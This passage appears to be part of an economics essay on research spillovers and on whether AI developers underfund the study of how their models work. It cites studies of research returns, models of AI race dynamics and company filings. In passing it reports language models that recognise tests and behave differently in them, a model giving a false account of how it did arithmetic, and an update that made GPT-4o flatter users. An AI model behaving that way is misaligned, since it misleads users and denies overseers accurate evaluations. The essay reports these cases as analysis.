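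The effect of market power on basic research is harder to judge. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and search advertising has paid for a great deal of its research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, launched in 2022. One possible reason Google did not launch such a product first is the replacement effect, since a chatbot could replace searches that earn advertising money. Another is that wrong answers from a chatbot could have damaged Google's reputation.

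Several developers of language models compete closely, and a new model can overtake the best one within months. Arrow considered a temporary lead that newcomers can challenge to be closer to competition than to monopoly. By that standard, the replacement effect should be weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company that stops improving its models will soon lose its old profits anyway. But neither has a protected income like Bell's to pay for research that might take ten years to be useful, and both have relied heavily on investors.

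## How much of the value of research goes to others

The square-root example assumed that a firm captured 40 percent of the value of its research. Real figures are hard to get because nobody keeps a record of everyone who benefits from a finding. Economists have instead estimated rates of return. A return of 20 percent means that an extra dollar of research adds 20 cents a year to output. If the social return is much higher than the private return, most of the value is going to others.

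### Separating spillovers from business stealing

One firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers, which economists call business stealing. In most data the two effects are mixed together. If Intel does neither better nor worse when IBM does more research, IBM's research may have had no effect on Intel, or the benefit of the knowledge Intel gained may have offset the business it lost.

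Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the effects by measuring how much firms overlap in the fields where they patent and, separately, in the industries where they sell. IBM and Intel have both patented a great deal in computing and semiconductors, but in the 1990s IBM mostly sold computers and services while Intel mostly sold chips, so IBM's research should have helped Intel. If two firms sell the same thing but use different technologies, each firm's research hurts the other.

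To measure closeness in technology, the researchers worked out what share of each firm's patents fell into each class of technology, and combined the shares like this:

closeness = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are the two firms' shares of patents in a class, and the sums run over all the classes. Closeness is 0 for firms with no class in common and 1 for firms with the same mix. Suppose one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has all its patents in batteries. Their closeness is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71. If the second firm has built up $100 million of research, it adds about $71 million to the first firm's pool of useful outside research.

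The researchers added up these amounts across all other firms to form one pool. They built a second pool, of rivals' research, in the same way, but based it on the industries in which firms sell. Then they estimated how a firm's sales, patents, research spending and stock market value change as each pool grows.

Firms in a promising field might all do more research and sell more without learning from each other. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits for R&D, as Arora, Belenzon and Sheer later did.

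### Private and social rates of return

Bloom and colleagues found that spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that the social return was at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 on 1,985 listed American firms, compared with 705 in the earlier study.

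| | Data to 2001 | Data to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Social return | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| Private return | 20.7% | 13.6% |
| Social return divided by private return | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The newer figures come from two short formulas:

social return = (Y/G) × (own effect + spillover effect)

private return = (Y/G) × (own effect + half of the rivalry effect)

Y/G is a firm's sales divided by its accumulated research, and for the median firm it was 2.345. The own effect is 0.015, so a firm's output rises by 0.015 percent when it does 1 percent more research. The spillover effect is 0.231, so its output rises by 0.231 percent when all the firms near it in technology do 1 percent more. The rivalry effect is 0.086, so its market value falls by 0.086 percent when its rivals do 1 percent more. Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of this fall comes from lost sales and half from lower prices, and counted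 only the lost sales as a gain to the rivals.

With these numbers, about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points in the private return come from business taken from rivals. The firm's own improvement in output gives it a return of only about 3.5 percent, which few companies would accept on a risky investment. So firms may fund much of the research that ends up helping everyone because they expect to take business from rivals.

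The assumption that half of the rivalry effect is lost sales matters less than the size of the spillover effect, which supplies nearly all of the social return. If all of the rivalry effect were lost sales, the private return would rise to about 24 percent, still less than half of the social return. If the true spillover effect were half the estimate, the social return would be about 31 percent.

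The formulas also assume that all firms have the same sales, research and links to other firms, which is plainly false. The data cover listed companies with patents, so they provide little evidence about firms that rely on secrecy or publish everything.

Lucking and colleagues' estimates of the social return to R&D were stable, at 64 percent in 1985 and about 60 percent in 2015. Around the dot-com boom, spillovers looked larger and rivalry weaker, which they attribute to the stock market's enthusiasm for companies that did a lot of research. The extra market value associated with a firm's own R&D was 37 percent lower in 2010–15 than in the late 1980s, which fits large companies' retreat from publishing science. But the effect of a firm's own R&D on its sales did not fall, so the research had not obviously become less useful.

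### Chance in public funding

Two studies of government grants get closer to an experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spends most of its budget on basic research. Committees score the applications, and each institute within the NIH funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it.

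In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues divided research into 14,085 areas, each covering one disease, one scientific field and one year. In each area, they looked at grant applications within 25 places of the funding cutoff and assumed that half would be funded. If an area has ten applications in this range and seven are funded, it has received two more grants than expected, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

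They then counted the patents that drug and biotechnology companies took out on related work, including patents that did not cite NIH research, to check whether public money replaces research that companies would have done anyway. If it did, the total number of company patents in an area would not change.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents, though this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Comparing areas using all changes in funding, not only the windfalls, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6. But this is weaker evidence that the funding caused the patents, because the NIH may give more money to areas that are about to advance quickly. The two estimates are fairly close, which is reassuring.

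More than half of the benefit went to diseases other than the one the money was meant for. In separate estimates, $10 million for one disease area produced about 1.4 patents mainly related to that area and 2.2 mainly related to others. This fits Nelson's point that basic research often produces results outside the funder's own business.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the patents were worth roughly $23 million in drug sales for each $10 million of grants, and their other methods give between $14 million and $28 million. They chose not to calculate a rate of return from these figures, which don't subtract the companies' costs, including the cost of developing the drugs. The figures also leave out any benefit to patients beyond the price they paid, and any research that changed medical practice without a patent.

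The NIH study measures how publicly funded research reaches companies. Academics have strong incentives to publish such research, but a company laboratory might have kept it secret, in which case a smaller share of its value would have reached others.

Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants and others don't, so firms with similar ideas can receive different amounts depending on their state. For every patent that the grant recipients produced, other inventors who benefited from spillovers produced three more.

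Counting citations would have missed many of these patents. An earlier version of the study, described in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals to patent classes and looked for extra patenting in those classes. Many of the extra patents were in quite different technologies from the ones the grants targeted. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) also concludes that these awards can stimulate complementary work by other firms.

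Energy grants to small firms have large spillovers even though they pay for work much closer to a product than most NIH research, so large spillovers are not limited to basic research. The result is a little surprising, because Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms has lower social returns, as more of these firms work in technological niches. One possible explanation is that the Department of Energy picks topics that matter to more than one firm. Another is that Bloom and colleagues studied companies listed on the stock market, and even a small listed company is much bigger than a typical grant recipient.

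About 60 percent of the energy spillovers stayed in the United States. Out of every four patents, the recipients produced one, other inventors in the United States produced 1.8, and inventors abroad produced 1.2. A government that cared only about its own country would ignore the patents produced abroad, so countries can underinvest for the same reason firms do.

### A calculation for the whole economy

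Comparisons between firms are useful for measuring benefits that appear soon and close to the original research. They mostly miss the benefits of a finding that opens up a new industry decades later, which is where basic research is supposed to matter most.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the return to research without tracing spillovers. If the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it left off, it would save that year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later advance would arrive a year late, so income would be about 1.8 percent lower in every following year than it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing 36 percent of one year's income today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar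 of research.

In symbols, with g for growth in income per person, r for the discount rate and x/y for the share of income spent on research, the benefit per dollar is:

(g/r) / (x/y)

These numbers already reflect failed projects, duplicated work and business stealing, because x includes all the costs and one firm's gain at another's expense adds nothing to national income.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that growth comes from research, costs nothing else and starts at once. Jones and Summers relaxed each part of this in turn:

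| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Growth comes from R&D alone, with no delay | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Growth also needs new equipment and buildings, with no delay | $4.00 |

They considered a delay of 6.5 years realistic and 10 years conservative. Assuming a 10-year delay and counting the full cost of equipment and buildings would lower the benefit to a little over $3. Some growth also comes from learning on the job and from ideas that no research budget paid for. If half of growth would have happened without research, every figure in the table should be halved. Other corrections raise the benefit, because official statistics understate improvements in products and leave out much of the gain in health, and because other countries also benefit from American research.

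These are averages over all research, so a high figure does not prove that spending is too low. At the best level of spending in the square-root example, the average dollar returns $2 but the last dollar returns $1. If value grew with the fifth root of spending, the average dollar would return $5 at the best level. Someone who thinks returns diminish that quickly could accept the $4 in the last row and still believe that the country spends enough.

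Bloom, Lucking and their colleagues estimate the return on an extra dollar, so their figures bear more directly on whether to spend more. But the size of the shortfall still depends on how fast returns fall. With the square-root curve, a social return 4.2 times the private one would mean that the best amount of research is about 18 times what firms spend. The economists Charles Jones and John Williams used a growth model and a social return of about 30 percent to argue in 1998 that the best amount was at least two to four times actual spending.

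### How firms can spend too much

Some economists have argued that firms can also overspend on research. One cause is business stealing. Suppose a drug company can spend $10 million to develop a slightly better version of a rival's drug. The new version would earn the company $12 million, $11 million of which would otherwise have gone to the rival, and would be worth an extra $3 million to patients. The company would make a $2 million profit, but the project would cost $10 million and bring the company, its rival and patients a combined gain of only $4 million before that cost.

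Races can also lead firms to spend too much on research. In the earlier example of three firms racing for a $40 million discovery, a fourth firm could spend $10 million and break even on average, since it would have a one-in-four chance of winning. The four would then spend $40 million in total, as much as the discovery is worth. This is less wasteful if nobody knows which approach will work, which is why Nelson argued for developing rival aircraft designs at the same time.

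In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an industry can spend too much on research in total while each firm does too little. Suppose the best plan is for one laboratory to spend $80 million on a process that cuts production costs by $10 a unit, and let every firm use it. Four competing firms might instead spend $30 million each on their own processes and cut costs by $6 a unit. The industry then spends $120 million and has higher production costs than it could have had for $80 million. Pankaj Tandon made a related argument in "Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research" (1983).

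Research can also use up the easy ideas, which makes later discoveries more expensive. A firm has no reason to take this into account, just as a fishing crew has no reason to leave fish for others.

Jones and Williams built a model in 2000 that weighed business stealing and duplicated research against spillovers and firms' inability to capture the full value of their inventions. With realistic numbers, firms in the model usually spent too little on research. They spent too much only when a lot of research was duplicated and interest rates were also high.

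The company data also suggest that the average firm isn't spending too much on research. In the formulas that Lucking and colleagues used, firms overinvest if the part of the rivalry effect that counts as stolen business is larger than the spillover effect. They estimated the first at 0.043 and the second at 0.231. They did find signs of something like a race. Since about 1995, firms have tended to do more research when their rivals do, and this tendency has grown. But the average firm would be overinvesting only if spillovers were also much weaker.

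A single industry could differ a lot from the average for all American firms. If the spillover effect were 0.03 and stolen business 0.08, with everything else the same, the social return would be about 11 percent and the private return about 22 percent, and firms would be doing too much research. Companies that make language models are close to each other in both technology and products, so they can learn a lot from each other and also take a lot of each other's business. We can't tell from the average which effect is larger for them.

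### Basic research inside the average

Average returns to all R&D mostly reflect development. According to the National Science Foundation figures that Jones and Summers cite, 63 percent of recent US R&D spending went to development, 20 percent to applied research and 17 percent to basic research. An average social return of 58 percent would be consistent with basic research returning 100 percent and everything else 49 percent, or with basic research returning 30 percent and everything else 64 percent.

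Fewer studies separate basic from applied research. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that firms fail to capture 68 percent of the spillovers of basic research across industries. They also note that several studies from the 1980s, by Edwin Mansfield, Albert Link and Zvi Griliches, found that a dollar of basic research raised a firm's own productivity more than a dollar of applied research did. This is odd, since sensible firms should move money into basic research until the difference disappears. Firms may demand a higher return because basic research is slow and risky, or the firms that do basic research may be the ones that are good at using it.

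A 2017 study found that basic and applied medical grants were about equally likely to contribute to patents. Together, the studies give fairly good reason to think that basic research has large spillovers, but much weaker reason to think that they are always larger than those of applied research.

### Which research is short

Tassey, in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, argued in 2005 that a gap between social and private returns does not automatically show underinvestment. He also thought that economists had paid too much attention to the total amount of research and too little to its composition. His point is easiest to see with made-up figures for an industry that spends $100 million:

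| | Spending | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product development | $90 million | 15% | 15% |
| General research that the whole industry can use | $10 million | 15% | 150% |
| Average | | 15% | 28.5% |

The average social return on research is almost twice the private return, but the industry underinvests only in general research and already does the right amount of product development. Private returns don't show this difference, because a sensible firm moves money between projects until they all earn about the same.

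Tassey divided an industry's technology into parts that firms have different reasons to pay for. Governments mostly pay for the underlying science, and firms pay for their own products. Between these is "generic technology", the stage at which somebody shows that a new idea can work. "Infratechnologies" are the measurement methods, tools and standards that everyone in an industry needs for research, production and sales. He thought firms tend to neglect generic technology and infratechnologies because rivals can use much of the result. Methods for studying the inside of AI models are somewhat like infratechnologies, since a good one would help any developer test its models.

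Tassey's distinction also applies to who pays for research. Firms may do too little of some kind of research while the country does enough of it, because a government or a university has filled the gap. Nelson recognized this problem in 1959, and comparing private with social returns on company research does not solve it. To tell whether a particular kind of research is underfunded, one has to look at total spending on it and the value of the next project.

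## The case that AI developers will underinvest in understanding their models

Nobody has measured what the next project on understanding AI models would be worth, so the case that developers will fund too little of this work rests mostly on their incentives. People who make the case often run three causes together:

- Spillovers: rivals can use findings they did not pay for.
- Harm to outsiders: when a badly understood model causes harm, much of it falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
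- The race: research that delays a developer's next model sends customers to its rivals.

Each cause could sink some worthwhile projects by itself, and together they make each other worse.

### A project that only society would fund

Suppose a developer could spend $15 million to find out why language models behave differently when they recognise a test. The answer would be worth $3 million to the developer and $2 million to each of its four rivals. It would also be worth $20 million to the public, because all five companies' models would do less harm. The total benefit would be $31 million, so society should pay for the project. But the developer would lose $12 million, so it would decline.

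If the five developers shared the cost, they would gain $11 million between them, which is $4 million less than the cost. Sharing it would lead them to consider the spillovers to one another, but not the benefit to the public.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Suppose each company's models cause a fifth of the harm that the project would prevent, and courts make each company pay for its share. The developer then counts another $4 million in avoided liability, for a total benefit of $7 million.

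| Who decides | Gain they count | Do they fund the $15 million project? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $3 million | No |
| Five developers sharing the cost | $11 million | No |
| One developer that pays for the harm it causes | $7 million | No |
| Five developers that share the cost and pay for the harm they cause | $31 million | Yes |

With other numbers, pooling might be enough. If the answer were worth $4 million to each rival, the five companies together would gain $19 million and go ahead.

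The race to release new models raises what a developer loses by funding a project to understand its models. Suppose a project costs $15 million and is worth $18 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. The developer would normally fund it. But if the project takes people and computing power away from the next model, that model might come out two months late and $5 million in profit might move to rivals. The project would then cost the developer $20 million, so the developer wouldn't fund it. The cost to society would still be about $15 million, because the rivals would gain what the developer lost. If all the competing developers delayed their models by two months, none would lose customers to the others.

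### Spillovers from safety research

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that AI developers undersupply research on preventing catastrophes, and he proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. Safety research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which economists find spill over more than physical assets do. Spillovers are usually largest when the research is exploratory. Safety research also has fixed, upfront costs.

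The fixed costs of research can discourage investment even if no findings leak to competitors. Cohen and Klepper's argument about firm size implies that when several companies share a market, each has fewer customers to spread those costs over.

Trout says that not all AI safety research is exploratory. Much of it improves established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Companies have refined this technique a great deal. But many experts doubt that such refinements will be enough for more capable systems, and some want systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, which would require breakthroughs. Trout also notes that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside models, began in earnest only about five years before he wrote,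 so there is probably a lot left to find.

This is a good reason to expect spillovers, but Trout doesn't measure them, and he says only that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply. His argument is also about safety research, which is different from basic understanding. Human feedback, for example, can make a model behave better without anyone learning how it works. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers still generally train, test, monitor and debug their models with techniques that don't rely on understanding what happens inside them. So a developer could spend a lot on safety and very little on basic understanding.

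If Trout is right about exploratory work, his argument probably applies more strongly to basic understanding than to safety research as a whole. The benefits of basic findings are also hard to trace, even within one company. Suppose an engineer reads about induction heads and a year later thinks of a better way to arrange training data. Nobody is likely to credit the interpretability team, so the manager who sets its budget won't count the benefit.

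### Benefits that go to customers

A developer may also fail to capture the benefits that its own customers get. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build it into their products. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

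The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data it uses.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency. In the main version of the model, only the agencies lose money from accidents, so the provider gains from safety only by charging higher fees.

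The provider may underinvest because its fees do not fully repay the investment. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $500 and save each of four agencies $200, and that the provider and each agency bargain to split the saving equally. The provider's fees would rise by $100 per agency, or $400. That is less than the training costs, so the provider does not do it, even though the agencies would save $800. The agencies would be better off paying the provider more to do the training, but each one bargains separately.

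Tsoy derives how far the provider falls short. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider's chosen amount of data, as a fraction of the best amount for the industry, is:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the share of the gains that the provider wins in bargaining, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are 0.5, the provider uses a quarter of the best amount. In the earlier square-root example, a firm also spent the square of the share it captured.

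The shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies can make up for it. In this made-up example, a data point costs the provider $1 and an agency $50. Because ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points do as much for an agency as 100 of its own. Each of the four agencies wants the equivalent of 200 of its own data points.

| | What the provider chooses | Cheapest way to reach the same safety |
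|---|---|---|
| Provider's data points | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Data points each agency adds | 150 | 100 |
| Total cost | $32,500 | $30,000 |

The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, and the provider's underinvestment wastes $2,500. But they are equally safe only because the agencies can do the work themselves. A travel agency can collect examples of bad answers about bookings, but it can't study the inside of a closed-weight model. If the provider did too little research into how its model works, its customers could not do the rest.

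The agencies, meanwhile, usually do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with a better chatbot takes business from the others. With four agencies offering fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's costs is worth three times as much to that agency as to the whole industry. With services this similar, the agencies also do more safety training than is best for the industry and its customers combined, although this measure leaves out harm to customers from accidents. Competition between the agencies can also push the provider to invest more, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

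Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and, in the main version, rival providers, so that version has no spillovers between developers. In the model, the provider makes the chatbot safer by training it on more data, and nobody learns why it gave bad advice. Better understanding might help the provider's training carry over to more tasks, which would raise ρ, but Tsoy treats ρ as fixed. So we can't use the model to determine whether providers will fund enough basic understanding.

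### Harm to outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a mismatch between the interests of AI companies and society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace. One of its examples is an AI system that people use to make sexual images of someone without their consent, where the victim bears the harm and the company that built the system doesn't.

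Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Chatbots that make up facts annoy their users and put off banks and other cautious buyers. A company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so Trout does not doubt that developers work hard on it. But a customer choosing between two chatbots has little reason to pay more for the one that is slightly less likely to help a stranger cause a disaster.

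As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports that some of them rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after releasing the model. He also mentions that OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, about 70 percent said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the question added biased AI decisions as an example of such research, the total stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the survey measured opinions about safety research in general, so it is weak evidence about how much companies spend on understanding their models. Evidence from other industries on whether competition reduces care is also thin. Trout cites a study in which more concentrated industries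 invested more in controlling pollution, and later work that contradicts it.

If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, companies have a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount they can afford to pay. A company worth $5 billion that caused $20 billion of damage would pay at most a quarter of it. Using figures from 2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion claim and that several AI start-ups probably could not. He concluded that companies' limited ability to pay was not the industry's main problem and that the race between AI developers probably mattered more.

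Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused might not try to understand its models. Suppose a model would cause $20 million of harm. A filter that blocks dangerous requests costs $2 million and prevents $15 million of that harm. A study of why the model goes along with such requests costs $15 million and would let the company prevent all of it. The filter saves the company $13 million after its cost, and the study would save it $5 million, so the company buys the filter. The study would then prevent only another $5 million of harm, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't fund it. If the study would also teach other researchers something worth $12 million, its total benefit would exceed its cost and society should still fund it, but the company has no reason to count the benefit to other researchers.

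Harm to outsiders leads developers to do too little basic research only where a better understanding of their models is the best way to prevent the harm. This argument for more basic research is weak if filters and outside tests will keep working, but much stronger if models will recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### The race

According to Trout, several AI start-ups lose a lot of money and depend on investors who expect fast growth. A start-up that falls behind may have to close or sell itself, so its owners probably worry more about this than about a rare disaster.

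*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development, which fits Trout's account. But they were playing a simplified game, and a company's board might behave differently.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. The risk may rise as the gap grows.

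A firm's profits rise at a rate α as it advances and fall at a smaller rate β as its rival advances. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk. An outcome is stable if neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
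| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing, and also pacing, where both firms keep level with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, a constant hazard of 0.5 means about a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year, and the firms can't keep to a safe pace when the hazard is below that level. These numbers are not estimates for real companies. The firms accept so much risk partly because profits nearly triple each year when both race, and partly because they count only their own losses in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

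Between the two cutoffs, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 times its starting yearly profit if it races, and 0.3396 times if it slows down for a while and its rival doesn't. Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

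In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't spend money to speed up safety progress. The model can therefore explain why firms would leave too little time for safety research to catch up, but it can't show that they would spend too little on it. It does suggest that this research has a benefit beyond the accidents it prevents directly, because it can help firms keep to a safe pace. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.4. If safety advances at a speed of 0.5, the firms can't keep to a safe pace. If better research raises the speed to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25, and pacing becomes a stable outcome. Both firms would benefit, whoever paid for the research, so each would have some reason to leave it to the other.

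Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers race. One is the contest for a commercial prize, and the other is that each developer counts only part of the risk that its speed creates for all of them. In the main calculation, three companies race through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a scenario and did not estimate them. The model then gives the following results:

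| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps a company win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three maximises their joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest would close most of the gap between the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 6 percent chance under the joint rule. If the contest stayed but each company counted in full the risk that its own research creates, the chance would fall to 33 percent, which also closes more than half of the gap. The effects of the two causes multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between them. The joint rule also counts only the companies' own profits, as the five developers did when they gained $11 million and turned down a project worth $31 million to society.

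Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of each company's computing power. In a separate calculation that raises the share to 25 percent for every company, the companies respond by putting more computing power into making their AI models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. Safety research lowers the risk in Gan's model whether it produces a better filter or a theory of how AI models work. Like the other models, Gan's can't be used to predict which of these two kinds of research companies would neglect.

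We expect the race between AI developers to harm slow research most. A three-year study of one model may end after everyone has stopped using that model, although general findings would stay useful for longer. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work with quicker results, as we would expect from the race. But Lindsey's reasons for the shift were partly technical, so it is weak evidence that competition is pushing out basic research.

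## The case that AI developers have reasons enough to pay

A developer that ignores every benefit to outsiders still has reason to fund research into its models if its own gains are large enough, as with project A in the first table. Those gains could come from fixing faults, selling to cautious businesses, complying with the law, attracting researchers and building more capable models.

The argument is strongest for companies with huge sales. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, 2026). If a better understanding of its models had raised those sales by half a percent, it would have brought in about $82 million more. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of revenue, so about $37 million of that would have been left, enough to pay for a lot of research.

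Developers also face the same kinds of fault repeatedly. Suppose a company releases two models a year, each with 30 serious faults that cost $1 million apiece to find and patch. If a general explanation of why such faults arise costs $40 million to develop and cuts the bill by a third, it saves $10 million per release. The research pays for itself in two years, even if every rival can read it for free, as long as the explanation still holds for the fourth model.

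### Finding and fixing faults

Faults that a developer misses can be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus warns that the company may discover a model's capabilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Tests of models' behaviour are also becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise them, which gives developers another reason to study how their models work internally.

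Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an experiment of this kind in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team gave a model a hidden flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. One team was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool, but it found the flaw by searching the training data. A fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. Access to the model and its training data clearly helped, but the experiment is weaker evidence that a developer needs to understand the model's mechanisms.

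Developers can often fix a fault without explaining it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and within days it went back to the previous version. It later worked out roughly which changes in training were to blame, which is useful to know but doesn't explain what had changed inside the model.

The need to fix faults therefore leads developers to use whatever works soonest. It gives them reason to fund deep understanding when patches keep failing, or when a fault is too well hidden to notice from the outside.

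### Selling reliability to businesses

Amodei has made the commercial case more openly than most. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Anthropic's safety information sheet for business customers similarly presents its research as leading to more explainable AI systems. In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

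If he is right, rivalry would increase spending on interpretability, because a company that fell behind would lose customers. Some of each company's gain would come at its rivals' expense, but the rivalry can still move spending closer to the best amount, as in the earlier example of two companies trying to impress the same buyer.

Anthropic has been more cautious with investors. In a September draft of its prospectus, it said that it believed in building reliable and secure AI systems and that "the market will reward it", according to Wang and Soni's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It added that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. In the October version, Anthropic warned that safety measures could make its models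 improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

We shouldn't read too much into either kind of statement. Companies use a prospectus to attract investors, but they also list every risk they can think of so that investors can't sue them later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. If so, the company may do more than it tells investors, but playing this down also suggests that it doesn't expect them to like paying for safety.

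Customers' behavior is better evidence. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to the quality of its models compared with rivals' models. Customers clearly pay for performance they can observe. This doesn't rule out that they also care about safety, since a newer model may also be more reliable. But they can't easily tell whether a developer understands why its model is reliable, so a developer that achieved the same reliability by trial and error could charge the same price.

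Better methods for detecting misuse would reduce the income a developer gets from customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. It says it is strengthening enforcement anyway, and that it doesn't know how much this will affect its growth.

### Legal and contractual demands

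A bank that refuses someone a mortgage in the United States has to give specific reasons. Amodei's essay uses mortgages as an example of a market where the law keeps AI models out because nobody can explain their decisions. A developer that could explain its model's decisions would have that market to itself for a while.

The investment firm Lightspeed makes the same argument in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability Is a False Dichotomy*. It says that when regulators ask how a system reached a decision, "the model said so" is not an answer, and that regulated industries will come to depend on interpretability. Lightspeed has invested in Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, so it stands to gain if this is true.

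The effect of a law requiring explanations depends on what regulators accept as one. A model can always write out reasons, but they may be false. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Circuit tracing showed that it had estimated the rough size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately. A law that accepts any plausible explanation rewards models that write well. To reward research into how models work, it would have to require true explanations, and regulators would need some way to tell the difference.

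Regulators also can't require a level of interpretability that no developer can achieve. Anthropic (2023) told the US government that developers could not yet meet a rule requiring interpretable models, though this might change as research advanced. It asked for government grants for interpretability work at universities, nonprofits and companies. A developer whose research made such a rule feasible might then have to comply with it, which gives developers a reason not to hurry that research.

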